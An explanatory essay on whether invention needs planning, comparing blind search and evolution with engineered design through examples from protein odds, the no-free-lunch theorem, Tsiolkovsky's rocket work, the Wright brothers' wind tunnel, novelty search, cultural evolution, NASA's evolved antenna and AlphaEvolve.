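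There are about 10^104 possible chains of 80 amino acids, and Keefe and Szostak had sampled fewer than one in 10^91 of them. They succeeded because a great many different chains work. Odds of one in 10^11 are about what you would get if eight or nine of the 80 positions each had to hold a particular amino acid and the rest could hold any.

The true odds for a protein on its own may be worse than this estimate. Each protein was joined to the strand of RNA that encoded it, and *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* (Brem, 2001) points out that the early winners seemed to use this RNA to hold on to the ATP. A motor also has to do more than bind ATP. If a machine needed five different proteins, each as rare as these and useless without the others, random sampling would find it about once in 10^55 tries, before allowing for the need for the five to fit together.

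Other functions are far more common. In *Emergence of antiphage functions from random sequence libraries*, Frumkin, Vassallo and colleagues (2025) put about 100 million partly random genes into *E. coli*, exposed the bacteria to a virus, and found 358 genes that protected them, or about one in 280,000. In a second library of about the same size, the genes could encode only nine kinds of amino acid and favored the ones that repel water. In that library 4,516 genes worked, or about one in 22,000, so this crude restriction on what to try raised p nearly thirteenfold.

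Protective genes are easy to find because the bacterium already has most of the machinery it needs to resist the virus. The genes that the team examined either triggered a stress response, which covers the cell in slime that keeps viruses out, or made the cell produce less of the surface protein that the virus attaches to. A random gene that changes an existing process is much easier to find than one that builds something new.

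Blind search does not sample evenly, because the mechanism that produces the variants makes some far more likely than others. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* argues from Dawkins's simulated creatures that this bias can matter more than selection. Counting the possible sequences is therefore not enough to work out evolution's odds, even though the bias involves no foresight.

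### Is any way of searching better in general?

The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, suggests that cleverness does not explain why a planner's guesses are better than chance. According to the theorem, all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

Suppose three untried designs, A, B and C, can each either work or fail, which makes eight possible worlds. If you try A and it works, four worlds remain. B works in two of these and C works in two, so testing A hasn't taught you which to try next. Even if B closely resembles A and C doesn't, B is no more likely to work when every combination counts equally. The same is true of a million designs. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, observes that a method that moves towards better scores loses to one that moves towards worse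 scores as often as it wins, if you weight the wins and losses by their size.

Wolpert assumes that all problems are equally likely in order to find out where a method's success comes from, and he is explicit that the theorem gives no reason to believe this assumption. He finds that success depends on how well the method matches the problems it meets. The theorem therefore does not imply that chance, evolution and engineering are equally good at inventing motors. Evolution does well because, in our world, a slightly altered copy of a working protein often still works. An engineer does well because the laws of motion stay the same over time and are the same for small and large objects. A planner's advantage over blind search is knowledge of this particular world, and a planner with false beliefs about it can easily do worse than chance.

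Wolpert applies the same argument to science. He imagines one scientist who trusts whichever method has predicted held-back data best, and another who trusts whichever has predicted it worst. Averaged over all possible universes, the two do equally well. We prefer the first because we assume that past success is a guide in our universe. Wolpert notes that this assumption, which hardly anyone disputes, is very difficult to write down mathematically.

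Wolpert mentions exceptions to the theorem in co-evolution, where competitors change in response to one another. The original theorem covers finite lists of options, and *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that, apart from a few extreme cases, no similar theorem holds for quantities that vary continuously, such as length or temperature. I don't think this changes the practical lesson, because even there a method has to fit the problem to do well.

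### A rocket on paper

Spaceflight shows how much a little knowledge of the right kind can do. A rocket that throws out 1% of its mass gains about 1% of the speed of its exhaust. To gain the same speed again, it has to throw out 1% of its remaining mass. Adding up these small gains produces the equation that ruled out spaceflight for the bombardier beetle. Rearranged, the equation gives the *mass ratio*, the rocket's mass with propellant divided by its mass without, as e raised to the power of the required speed divided by the exhaust speed.

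Engineers can compare two rocket designs by calculation, without building either. Reaching orbit takes a change in speed of about 9.4 kilometres a second, including the allowance for gravity and drag. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres a second, a rocket's starting mass has to be about 23 times its final mass, so a 100-tonne rocket would reach orbit weighing 4.4 tonnes, including its engines and empty tanks. Hydrogen and oxygen in a good modern engine give an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, which lowers the ratio to 8.5 and leaves nearly 12 tonnes.

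Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a schoolteacher in a small Russian town, worked out most of how to reach space by rocket in *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (1903). He first ruled out the alternatives. Balloons can't leave the atmosphere. A cannon 300 metres tall could in principle throw instruments 300 kilometres up, but during the launch they would weigh a thousand times more than usual and be crushed. That left rockets. He knew from the rocket equation that he needed the fastest exhaust, so he looked for the reaction that releases the most energy per kilogram of product. Chemists had already measured these energies for other purposes.

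| Product of the reaction | Energy released, in Tsiolkovsky's units per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Water, from hydrogen and oxygen | 3,825 |
| Silicon dioxide | 3,654 |
| Carbon dioxide | 2,204 |
| Sulfur dioxide | 1,250 |
| Copper oxide | 546 |

Silicon releases almost as much energy as hydrogen per kilogram of combustion product, but Tsiolkovsky rejected it because the product is not a gas. He chose liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, and calculated that if all the energy went into motion, the exhaust would leave at 5.7 kilometres a second. Propellant weighing three times as much as the rest of the rocket would then nearly put it in orbit, and six times as much would nearly free it from Earth's gravity. A rocket stage burning liquid hydrogen first flew successfully sixty years later, in 1963.

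The same equation shows why it helps a rocket to drop parts on the way. A 100-tonne rocket with an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres a second has to burn 95.6 tonnes of propellant to reach orbit, which leaves 4.4 tonnes. If its tanks and engines weigh 6% as much as the propellant, they weigh 5.7 tonnes, so the rocket could not reach orbit even without cargo. If the same rocket is split into two stages that each supply half the speed, and the first is discarded when empty, it can deliver 2.6 tonnes of cargo. Tsiolkovsky later analyzed such a "rocket train". Wernher von Braun and Frederick Ordway, whom History of Information quotes in *Tsiolkovsky Begins Modern Spaceflight Theory*, credit him with the first sophisticated treatment of the idea, though makers of fireworks had been using it for at least two hundred years. As far as anyone knows, only the equation showed that staging was the way to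 reach orbit.

Tsiolkovsky compared these rockets using a few pages of algebra and some numbers from chemistry books, whereas a blind search would have had to build them to find out which were better. He still had no rocket, and he wrote that the problem needed a thousand times more work than he had put in. He had only sketched the cooling and steering.

### Two hundred wings in a box

The Wright brothers also had a theory, but its predictions were wrong. NASA reports that their 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they had calculated from the tables of German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal. According to *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel*, finding a design that worked could have taken them several lifetimes at one new glider a year.

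The brothers tried to find out which input to their lift calculation was wrong. One was the Smeaton coefficient, a number for the pressure of moving air that engineers had used since the eighteenth century. Its accepted value was 0.005, but the brothers' experience with kites and gliders pointed to about 0.0033, as NASA explains. That difference accounted for the loss of a third of the calculated lift, but they had lost two thirds, so they suspected that Lilienthal's tables were wrong as well.

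To check Lilienthal's tables, the Wright brothers built a wooden box with a fan at one end and spent nearly a month getting the air to flow through it evenly. They cut small wings out of sheet steel in their bicycle shop and mounted them on balances that measured lift and drag. In October 1901 they quickly tried between one and two hundred shapes, then studied the best few dozen more carefully, changing one feature at a time. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission counts 38 shapes at 45 angles each, or 1,710 combinations, and says the brothers finished by mid-December. To their surprise, the tables were largely correct, but the curve of Lilienthal's wings was inefficient, so they chose a better one. Their 1902 glider flew much better than its predecessor, and the powered aircraft followed in 1903.

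The Wright brothers' wind tunnel was cheaper than a glider, and it also let them solve the problem of flight in steps instead of all at once. An aircraft needs good wings, a good propeller, enough power and a means of control, and it can't fly if any of them is missing. Natural selection could favour a wing for its lift only if the wing already benefited the animal. The brothers could choose a wing for its lift and drag alone, because they knew these were what mattered and could measure both on a strip of steel a few centimetres long. They used the same results to design their propellers. In Avida, the evolving programs needed rewards for simpler functions before they could perform the logic function EQU, and the researchers had to supply those rewards. Engineers who understand a machine can set such intermediate goals for themselves.

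### Judging an idea before trying it

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), an essay about whether AI abilities might suddenly outgrow people's control, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that progress in both evolution and science has the same three ingredients. Something has to *generate* variants, something has to *select* the better ones, and the results have to *accumulate*, so that new variants build on earlier successes.

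Byrnes then distinguishes two kinds of selection. One tests an idea against new evidence from outside. The other judges whether the idea is plausible, consistent with itself and consistent with what you already know. Evolution uses only the first, while mathematicians have relied almost entirely on the second for most of history. Byrnes writes that a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without having run an experiment. Most other intellectual work combines both methods.

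Judgement raises p in the earlier arithmetic. If an inventor has a thousand ideas, one of them good, and can rule out 990 of the bad ones, the odds of picking the good one improve from one in a thousand to one in ten before any are tried. Byrnes concludes that evolution "is limited to tasks that allow an extraordinary amount of trial and error", whereas new technology depends mainly on judgement. The claim about evolution is right, though even that many trials are not enough without stepping stones. How much human inventors rely on judgement is disputed.

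Byrnes was answering Quintin Pope, another writer on AI safety, who argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that evolution is a poor analogy for how AI systems learn. Pope thinks an AI could get far ahead of human knowledge in only a few ways, one of which is to collect new data very fast, for instance by running its own biology experiments. On that view, new data is the bottleneck, and you could measure an AI's lead by counting its experiments and training runs.

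Byrnes calls this "complete nonsense". He compares experiments to fuel, and judgement to the engine and steering wheel, because somebody has to decide which experiment is worth doing and what its result means. He points out that in any field some scientists have made far more progress than others from the same amount of measurement, and that in his own field, neuroscience, the necessary data is often already in papers that nobody has analyzed properly. Tsiolkovsky's work supports this view, since he ran no experiments on fuels and got the right answer from other people's results.

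### What selection can't do

In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates how unreliably and slowly evolution spreads useful mutations. His example is a mutation that gives its bearers 3% more offspring, which is a large advantage for a mutation. Its chance of spreading through the population is about twice the advantage, or 6%. Otherwise it dies out by bad luck, usually while only a few individuals carry it. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size and s is the advantage. For a population of 100,000, that comes to 768 generations.

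These figures suggest that the earlier estimate of 5,000 trials for evolution is too low. If a helpful mutation has to appear about seventeen times before it becomes established, the five steps take around 83,000 trials, plus the time each mutation needs to spread.

Evolution has even more difficulty with changes that depend on one another. Suppose mutation B gives a 5% advantage, but only to individuals that also have mutation A. When 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is about one in a thousand. B is therefore unlikely to spread until A is common. A programmer, by contrast, can write a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. According to Yudkowsky, this is possible partly because people can design a part to work with another that doesn't exist yet, change several things at once, learn from a single test, and work out where a problem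 lies.

That last ability may matter the most. If a program has a hundred parts and the programmer gets each one right 99% of the time, the program works on the first attempt only 37% of the time. At 90%, it works about once in 38,000 attempts. Programmers are usually less than 99% reliable, but they don't need to be perfect on the first attempt, because they can use an error message or a quick test to find the broken part, then fix it and keep the other ninety-nine. A mutation that breaks one part of an animal can kill it, and the parts that worked are then lost too.

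Yudkowsky's account slightly understates what evolution can do. In species that reproduce sexually, many helpful mutations can spread at the same time and end up in the same descendants. He is right that foxes can't borrow venom from snakes, but bacteria of different species often swap genes, and the rotary motors evolved in bacteria.

In a second essay, *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, he stresses that evolution and intelligence can both hit a very small target in a very large space of possible designs, whereas jumbling a car's atoms would never produce a working car. For most of the history of life, brains could not compete with evolution at this. A beaver builds dams but can't work out how to build a hive, and what a cat learns in its lifetime is lost when it dies. Human brains began to rival evolution when they could both work on almost any problem and pass on the results.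 In Byrnes's scheme, cats have generation and selection but lack accumulation.

### When the model is wrong

However, models are often wrong. The Smeaton coefficient was about 50% too high, and engineers relied on it for well over a century. Tsiolkovsky's figure for exhaust speed was about 30% higher than hydrogen engines achieve. He also repeated a report that iron becomes dozens of times stronger in liquid air, which experiments later disproved. He expected chemists to discover lighter elements that would release far more energy than hydrogen. He could not have worked out from his equations which of his beliefs were false.

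A mistaken model does more damage when it rules out ideas that would work. Suppose the inventor with a thousand ideas for each of five changes judges them before testing, and keeps 90% of the good ideas and 1% of the bad ones. About one in twelve of the ideas kept is good, up from one in a thousand. But the chance of keeping all five good ideas is 0.9^5, or 59%. The rest of the time, the inventor has rejected something essential, and no amount of testing the remaining ideas will succeed. A 1920 *New York Times* editorial made this kind of mistake when it dismissed Goddard's plans on the ground that a rocket would have nothing to push against in a vacuum. A blind search avoids this mistake because it doesn't reject ideas before testing them.

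Byrnes also considers that a sceptic might argue that the fields in which people rely on judgement alone, such as moral philosophy, economics and military strategy, are the ones that make no progress, and that generals give up a bad strategy only after it has lost them several battles. He thinks this argument has "a kernel of truth" but goes much too far. Mathematics is the best counterexample, although mathematical errors are unusually hard to deny once someone points them out.

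For physical inventions the sceptics have a stronger case, because every planned invention in this section had to be tested, and tests take time. If a model cuts the number of trials from 5,000 to 50 and each trial takes a day, the work takes less than two months. But if each trial takes three years and depends on the result of the last, the work still takes 150 years. When trials are that slow, a faster test helps more than a better theory. The Wrights gained most from replacing a test that took a year with one that took minutes, though they needed some theory to know that a strip of steel could stand in for a wing.

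## Is human invention really planned?

Inventors usually tell their stories after they have succeeded, and they tend to leave out failures and lucky accidents. Researchers in several fields, from psychology to economics, suspect that invention is much closer to evolution than these stories suggest, with people trying things for weak reasons, keeping what works and finding the explanation afterwards. If they are right, even the best human inventors are poor examples of planned invention.

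### Campbell's argument that new ideas are blind

In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell made the best-known case that human invention is not really planned, in a theory he called "blind variation and selective retention". He reasoned that if people could work out from existing knowledge that an idea would succeed, they would only be using what they already knew, so a real gain in knowledge has to come from trying something whose result nobody could foresee. Successful attempts therefore start out as blind as failed ones, and people can tell them apart only by their results.

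Campbell restated his theory in his last paper, published after his death in a journal issue that Callebaut and Riedl (1997) introduced in *Preface*. The theory gives a large role to shortcuts such as eyesight, which lets an animal find a wall without walking into it, so Campbell did not think that people stumble around like bacteria. But evolution found the eye by blind search, and he argued that using any shortcut still involves some blind search.

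The word "blind" has caused a lot of confusion, some of it the fault of the theory's defenders. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, admits that he was wrong to equate it with "random", which Campbell never did. Someone who tries the keys on a ring one after another isn't acting randomly, but is blind in Campbell's sense because they don't know which key fits.

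Simonton now describes each idea with three numbers between 0 and 1. The first, p, is how likely the person is to think of the idea straight away. The second, u, is how useful it turns out to be, and the third, v, is how well the person knew its usefulness beforehand. A low v means a blind idea. When James Watson was working out how the four bases of DNA pair up, he knew that one of four arrangements had to be right, so v was about 0.25 for each. Simonton defines an idea's creativity as

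(1 − p) × u × (1 − v).

If someone already knows exactly how useful an idea will be, v is 1 and the idea's creativity is zero. This makes Campbell's claim true largely by definition. Gary Cziko, who is sympathetic to Campbell, concedes in *Without Miracles* that the claim can look like "a bachelor is an unmarried male", though he thinks it can also be stated so that evidence could refute it. Simonton's formula also gives odd results. If Tsiolkovsky was 90% sure that hydrogen and oxygen would make the best rocket fuel, his idea's creativity can't exceed 0.1, even though nobody had ever built such a rocket.

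A better reply to Campbell is that an idea can be informed without being certain. Simonton accepts this, and says that an idea can be both guided and blind. Campbell's argument shows only that v is below 1 for anything new, but how far below matters enormously. In the earlier example of five simultaneous changes, better guesses cut the number of trials by a factor of ten billion, yet Campbell would call those guesses blind too.

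### Wheels, wings and the feel of an aircraft

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, used Campbell's theory to study how designers work. According to *the blind man's knowing* (McCarty, 2003), Vincenti took "blind" to mean exploring without adequate guidance rather than at random.

One of his cases is the retractable landing gear. In the early 1930s, designers knew that exposed wheels slowed an aircraft. They could fold the wheels away, which added weight, cost and maintenance, or leave them fixed and enclose them in streamlined covers. The power needed to overcome drag rises with the cube of speed, so the same wheels waste about sixteen times as much power at 250 miles an hour as at 100. Designers could therefore expect folding wheels to be the better choice in a fast enough aircraft, but they could not work out exactly how fast it had to be.

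The Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty* reports that designers took about a decade to settle on retractable gear for aircraft flying faster than 200 to 250 miles an hour. Part of the solution came from outside aviation. Retractable gear was prone to leaks until 1940, when designers adopted the rubber O-ring, which the independent inventor Niels Christensen had perfected while working on car brakes.

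John Northrop was among the last designers to give up fixed wheels. The engineer John Lienhard concludes from Vincenti's study that Northrop helped everyone learn the limits of streamlined wheel covers by taking them as far as they would go. This process is close to the one Campbell described, except that the designers themselves selected from a few sensible options by weighing speed, cost and upkeep.

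Some of Vincenti's other cases involved less foresight. In 1937 David Davis, an inventor working alone, persuaded an aircraft company to test a wing whose shape he had derived from a formula with no sound basis in aerodynamics. The wing did so well in the wind tunnel that the engineers suspected a fault in the tunnel. They couldn't explain the result, but the company used the wing on the B-24 bomber, of which American factories built more than 18,000.

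Designers sometimes had to discover what to aim for as well. The Wright brothers deliberately built unstable aircraft, which the pilot had to correct constantly, while many European designers wanted aircraft that steadied themselves. *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?*, by Vincenti in Invention & Technology, describes how the community took more than a century to settle the question, with very little explicit discussion. Engineers gradually turned pilots' feelings about whether an aircraft was easy to fly into measurable quantities, such as how hard the pilot must pull on the stick to produce a given acceleration. Later designers could aim for those numbers from the start.

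### Breeding a skull by accident

A clear goal can hinder the search for a solution. Campbell noticed this in the Logic Theorist, a 1950s program that proved theorems in logic. It kept only the changes that made a formula look more like its target. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020) quotes Campbell's comment that such a rule greatly reduces the search but misses roundabout solutions that at first look less like the target.

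The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue against ambitious goals in general. They say the stepping stones to a great invention usually don't resemble it, so people who keep only what looks like progress will throw them away.

Their favourite evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures. A small network of mathematical functions draws each picture by turning the position of every point into a shade of grey. Users see fifteen pictures and pick the most appealing ones, and the program makes altered copies of them. Users can also continue from pictures that others have published. One line of pictures produced a convincing skull after 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the people who chose them were not trying to make a skull.

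Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to breed six of these pictures again, this time on purpose. They used the same program but replaced the human user with a score for how closely a picture matched the target. They ran it twenty times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations of 150 pictures each.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 |
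|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The original skull took 74 generations of fifteen pictures, or 1,110 pictures in all, while each failed attempt to repeat it went through 4.5 million. The score worked in a separate test, where the program had the right network for the simple pattern and only had to adjust its connection strengths, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded. But the early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye, so any score based on resemblance would have eliminated them. Even the successful runs produced more complicated networks, because they built up the picture piece by piece. Their networks for the crescent used about twenty functions, compared with seven in the original.

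These results are striking, but the comparison is unfair in one respect. Woolley and Stanley chose their targets from pictures that users had already found, and nobody has shown that users could breed a skull on request. Woolley and Stanley call that "virtually impossible", and say that people who come to the site wanting a particular picture often leave frustrated. Picbreeder therefore shows that exploring without a goal can find *something* good. That is enough for an artist, but not for someone who needs a working pump. Woolley and Stanley would reply that search methods should be judged by the variety of what they discover, which makes sense for evolution but not for most engineering projects.

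### A robot that ignores the exit

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, ran a fairer test, in which both methods had to solve the same problem. They evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The goal-directed method favored robots that finished closer to the exit in a straight line. The other method, *novelty search*, ignored the exit and favored robots that finished somewhere new. It gave each robot the score

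ρ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k,

where the d's measure how far its finishing point was from the k nearest finishing points of other robots, including unusual ones from the past. A third method selected robots at random. A run on the two enclosed mazes could try up to 250,000 robots.

| Maze | Goal-directed | Novelty search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
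| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not reported |

The hard maze has dead ends close to the exit, and many goal-directed robots ended up in them. To leave a dead end, a robot first had to move away from the exit, which lowered its score. Novelty search avoided this problem because once many robots had finished in a dead end, finishing there was no longer new.

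Novelty search did hardly better than the goal-directed method in the third maze, which was missing two of its walls. A robot could wander off into empty space and keep finding new places to stop forever, without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search had worked in the enclosed maze because there were only so many places to go, and Lehman and Stanley say that it is not a panacea. The set of possible machines is much more like the open maze than the enclosed one.

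### Does the argument apply to engineering?

The robots failed because their goal was paired with a bad theory of mazes, which counted straight-line closeness to the exit as progress. Anyone with a map would measure the distance along the corridors instead. By that measure, dead ends score badly and every step on the right path is an improvement, so the same goal is no longer misleading.

Engineers often have some guide to which steps will lead to their goal. Goddard knew from the rocket equation that exhaust speed mattered more than how far his early rockets flew. Before he flew any liquid-fuelled rocket, he ran tests with gunpowder-like fuels and raised exhaust speeds from about 300 metres a second in ordinary rockets to more than 2,000. He knew that a steel nozzle bolted to a test stand was a step towards a spacecraft, even though the two don't look alike.

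Stanley and Lehman have a stronger case when the goal is several inventions away. Their later book gives the example of the computer. Charles Babbage tried to build a general-purpose computing machine from the 1830s on, and he sensibly worked with gears. The first fast electronic computers used vacuum tubes instead, about 18,000 of them in the ENIAC of 1945. Engineers had developed the tubes for radio, using an effect first noticed in light bulbs. No theory available to Babbage could have led him to study lamps, which did not yet exist in a practical form. A model can identify stepping stones only as far ahead as it can predict, and for distant inventions people have relied on the work of others who were pursuing different goals.

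### Improving what nobody understands

Some inventions seem to have needed hardly any theory. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide compounds. In the Colombian Amazon, Tukanoan women scrape, grate and wash the roots, separate the liquid from the solids, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but it can leave enough poison to cause harm over several years. Someone who skipped the other steps would save a lot of work and notice nothing wrong. The plant reached Africa without the full recipe, and chronic cyanide poisoning still occurs there centuries later.

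Similarly, cooks in Central America knew nothing about vitamins, but they treated maize with lime or ash, which releases a vitamin that the body otherwise can't absorb. Europeans adopted the crop without this step, and many people who ate little else developed pellagra, which can be fatal.

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue in *The cultural evolution of technology* that people spread across the globe by gradually building up locally useful tools, a process much faster than genetic adaptation. Muthukrishna and Henrich go further in *Innovation in the Collective Brain*, describing whole societies as "collective brains" whose inventions come from lucky accidents, recombination and small improvements. On this view, how fast a society invents depends heavily on how many people exchange ideas, how accurately they copy one another and how much they differ.

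In 2019, Maxime Derex, who studies cultural evolution, and his colleagues tested whether people can improve a device without understanding it. They gave French university students a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight on each, and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel is easier to spin when the weights are near the axle, and it gets a better start when they are off balance in the right direction.

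The students worked in chains of five. Each had five tries and passed their last two settings and speeds to the next person. Everyone also took a test in which they predicted the faster wheel in each of ten pairs. Over the fourteen chains, the average speed rose from 123.6 to 145.7 metres an hour, which cut the descent from about 29 seconds to 25. The best possible speed was about 154. But the average test score was 4.6 out of 10 for the first students and 4.5 for the last, so the last students understood the wheels no better than the first.

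In another fourteen chains, each student could also pass on a written theory, but this did not noticeably speed up the improvement. Of the 56 theories that students inherited, only 6 covered both of the factors that matter, 32 covered one and 18 covered neither. Students who inherited a theory about one factor did better on that half of the test and worse on the other half, apparently because they stopped exploring the other factor.

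The experiment shows that understanding isn't always necessary, but the students were not searching blindly. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the cognitive scientist Olivier Morin praises the study but points out that learners "do not tinker at random". The students mostly avoided settings that made the wheel worse in both respects, and Derex and colleagues agree that these good intuitions probably sped up progress. François Osiurak and colleagues, who think technical reasoning drives much of this kind of progress, partly repeated the experiment in 2021 and found that understanding did rise along with speed. The claim that understanding stays flat is therefore less secure than the claim that the wheels get better.

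The task also suited trial and error unusually well. The wheel had four parts to adjust, and the students got a reliable score in half a minute. People preparing manioc had no such quick test and may have needed many generations to work out the recipe. Alex Mesoudi, one of Derex's co-authors, takes a sensible middle position in *Blind and Incremental or Directed and Disruptive* (2021). He rejects both the view that cultural variation is blind and the view that culture can't evolve because people direct it. He wants researchers to study the different ways people direct it.

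### The adjacent possible

Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, describes evolution as moving into the *adjacent possible*, meaning everything that is one step away from what already exists. The economist Roger Koppl, Kauffman and others have turned this into an equation for technology. The economist Arthur Diamond (2026), in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, explains its terms and then attacks it. In outline,

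M(t + 1) = M(t) + P × [α₁ × C(M, 1) + α₂ × C(M, 2) + α₃ × C(M, 3) + …].

M is the number of kinds of goods in the economy, and C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. αᵢ is the fraction of those combinations that are plausible, and P is the chance that a plausible one yields something valuable.

Suppose goods combine only in pairs, and one pair in a thousand yields a new good in each period. Ten goods make 45 pairs, so a new good appears only about once in 22 periods. Going from ten goods to twenty takes nearly 110 periods, reaching a hundred takes about 85 more, and reaching a thousand then takes only about 20. Economic growth followed a similar pattern. It was almost flat for thousands of years and then shot up. Koppl and his co-authors conclude that the Industrial Revolution was "inevitable" and needs no special explanation from culture or institutions.

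Diamond objects that the equation leaves out what inventors and entrepreneurs do. It produces the right curve only if P and the α's stay fixed, but they depend on patents, funding, persistence, and whether a government rewards its inventors or imprisons them. A bad enough government could push them close to zero, and then nothing would be inevitable. The equation also doesn't explain why the Industrial Revolution began in England. Diamond tells stories of people such as Wilbur Wright and Steve Jobs to show that individuals can make leaps.

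He is right about the fixed numbers, but the equation also has a more basic problem. A thousand goods make about 166 million groups of three, and nobody could try them all. Someone has to judge which are plausible, and the equation hides that judgement inside α. But Diamond's stories don't refute the idea of the adjacent possible. However determined they were, the Wrights could not have flown a powered aircraft before light petrol engines existed.

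The jet engine is evidence both for and against the view that invention is planned. *The structure of invention* (2016) accepts that some technologies arise by varying old ones, but asks how that could explain inventions such as radar or the turbojet. Nobody got a turbojet by gradually altering a piston engine. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany developed turbojets independently, and both had one running in 1937, which suggests that the invention had become feasible. But Whittle had chosen it from a vast number of possible combinations by calculating what would still work at high speed in thin air. He had much less theory to guide him on combustion, and he and his engineers struggled for years with one burner after another.

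### Where the blind part goes

Thomas Edison began work on his light bulb with a calculation, although the bulb is famous as a triumph of trial and error. The same current flows through a lamp and the wires that feed it, so the ratio of the power wasted in the wires to the power used by the lamp equals the ratio of their resistances. If the lamp has a hundred times the resistance, the wires can have a hundredth of the cross-section and still waste the same fraction of power. Copper was expensive, and earlier lamps had a resistance of only a few ohms, so Edison looked for a filament with a resistance of about a hundred ohms.

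From that he knew what he needed, but not what to make it from. A filament also had to survive great heat and last for hundreds of hours, and as Simonton notes, candidates often failed on one requirement or another. By his own count, Edison tried about 6,000 plant materials before he settled on carbonized bamboo. He had guidance in setting the specification, but his search for a material to meet it was blind, or nearly so. He foresaw even less of what else his work might lead to. In the early 1880s he noticed a current crossing the empty space inside a bulb and patented a use for it, but did little more with it. Others later used that effect to make the vacuum tube.

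By the early twentieth century, engineers knew that a hotter filament gives more light for the same power and that tungsten has the highest melting point of any metal, about 3,400 °C, so they no longer had to test thousands of plants. But tungsten was too brittle to draw into wire, and no theory explained how to soften it. William Coolidge at General Electric needed several years of experiments to find a way. Better knowledge had narrowed the problem from choosing a material to making wire from it, but part of the search was still blind.

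## Have AI systems already invented things that no human planned?

Instead of doing trial and error by hand, engineers can specify what a part must do, let a program evolve candidate designs in a simulator, and build the best one without drawing it themselves. Whether that counts as invention without a human plan depends on which of the five inputs people supplied: the goal, the rules of the world, prior knowledge, the verifier or the design.

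### A bent wire in orbit

In March 2006 NASA launched three small satellites, each carrying an antenna that looked like a bent paperclip. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center had evolved the antenna's shape. Each candidate was a short list of instructions for bending wire, such as how far to go forward and how many degrees to turn. A standard simulator calculated how the resulting antenna would behave. The fitness function penalized weak signals in the directions that mattered and power that bounced back into the transmitter.

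A contractor had designed a conventional antenna for the same job, with wires wound in a helix. The team measured an efficiency of 38% for a pair of these antennas and 93% for a pair of evolved ones. Then the mission's managers changed the planned orbit, so the antenna had to cover a different part of the sky. The team adjusted the fitness function, ran the search again and had a new antenna ready to test in about a month.

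People set the goal and wrote the simulator, but nobody designed the antenna's shape. Differences between the simulation and reality caused little trouble because the laws of electromagnetism are very well understood and a bent wire is a simple object. The search was also narrow, since its instructions could describe only wires, so it could never have found a dish antenna.

### A language model in place of random changes

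The antenna program altered its candidates at random. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, asks an LLM for the changes instead. It repeats five steps:

1. It takes a parent from a store of earlier programs, which includes some unusual ones as well as the best.
2. It writes a prompt containing the task, the parent, a few other good programs and their scores.
3. The LLM proposes a change to the parent's code.
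4. An evaluation function runs the new program and scores it, often with a quick test first to weed out failures.
5. If the new program scores well or differs usefully from the others, it goes into the store and can become a parent itself.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way of multiplying two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers. The method taught in school takes 64 multiplications, the one Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49, and AlphaEvolve's takes 48. Saving one multiplication matters because a computer can treat a huge grid as a 4-by-4 grid of smaller ones and use the method again at every level. For an n-by-n grid, the work then grows as about n^2.79 instead of n^2.81.

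DeepMind tried the system on more than fifty mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about three quarters of them and beat it on about a fifth. For the kissing problem in eleven dimensions, it found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centers, and it sped up part of the software used to train Google's LLMs by 23%.

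These are modest improvements to things people had already studied, but they show how the method differs from both blind search and planning. In the earlier arithmetic, the LLM's knowledge of code raises p, the chance that a guess is right, and the store of programs lets the search proceed in steps. DeepMind tested whether both mattered, and the results got worse when it kept giving the LLM the same starting program instead of its improved descendants, or when it used only a small LLM.

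A single change may well involve some planning, since the LLM can reason about why a program is slow. But nothing in the system plans the whole series of changes, and the LLM does not have to know which of its ideas are good. Most of them fail, and the system uses the score to pick out the good ones.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

In AlphaEvolve, the programs evolve while the system that improves them stays the same. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", which would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are almost never available for real software, so the idea remained theoretical.

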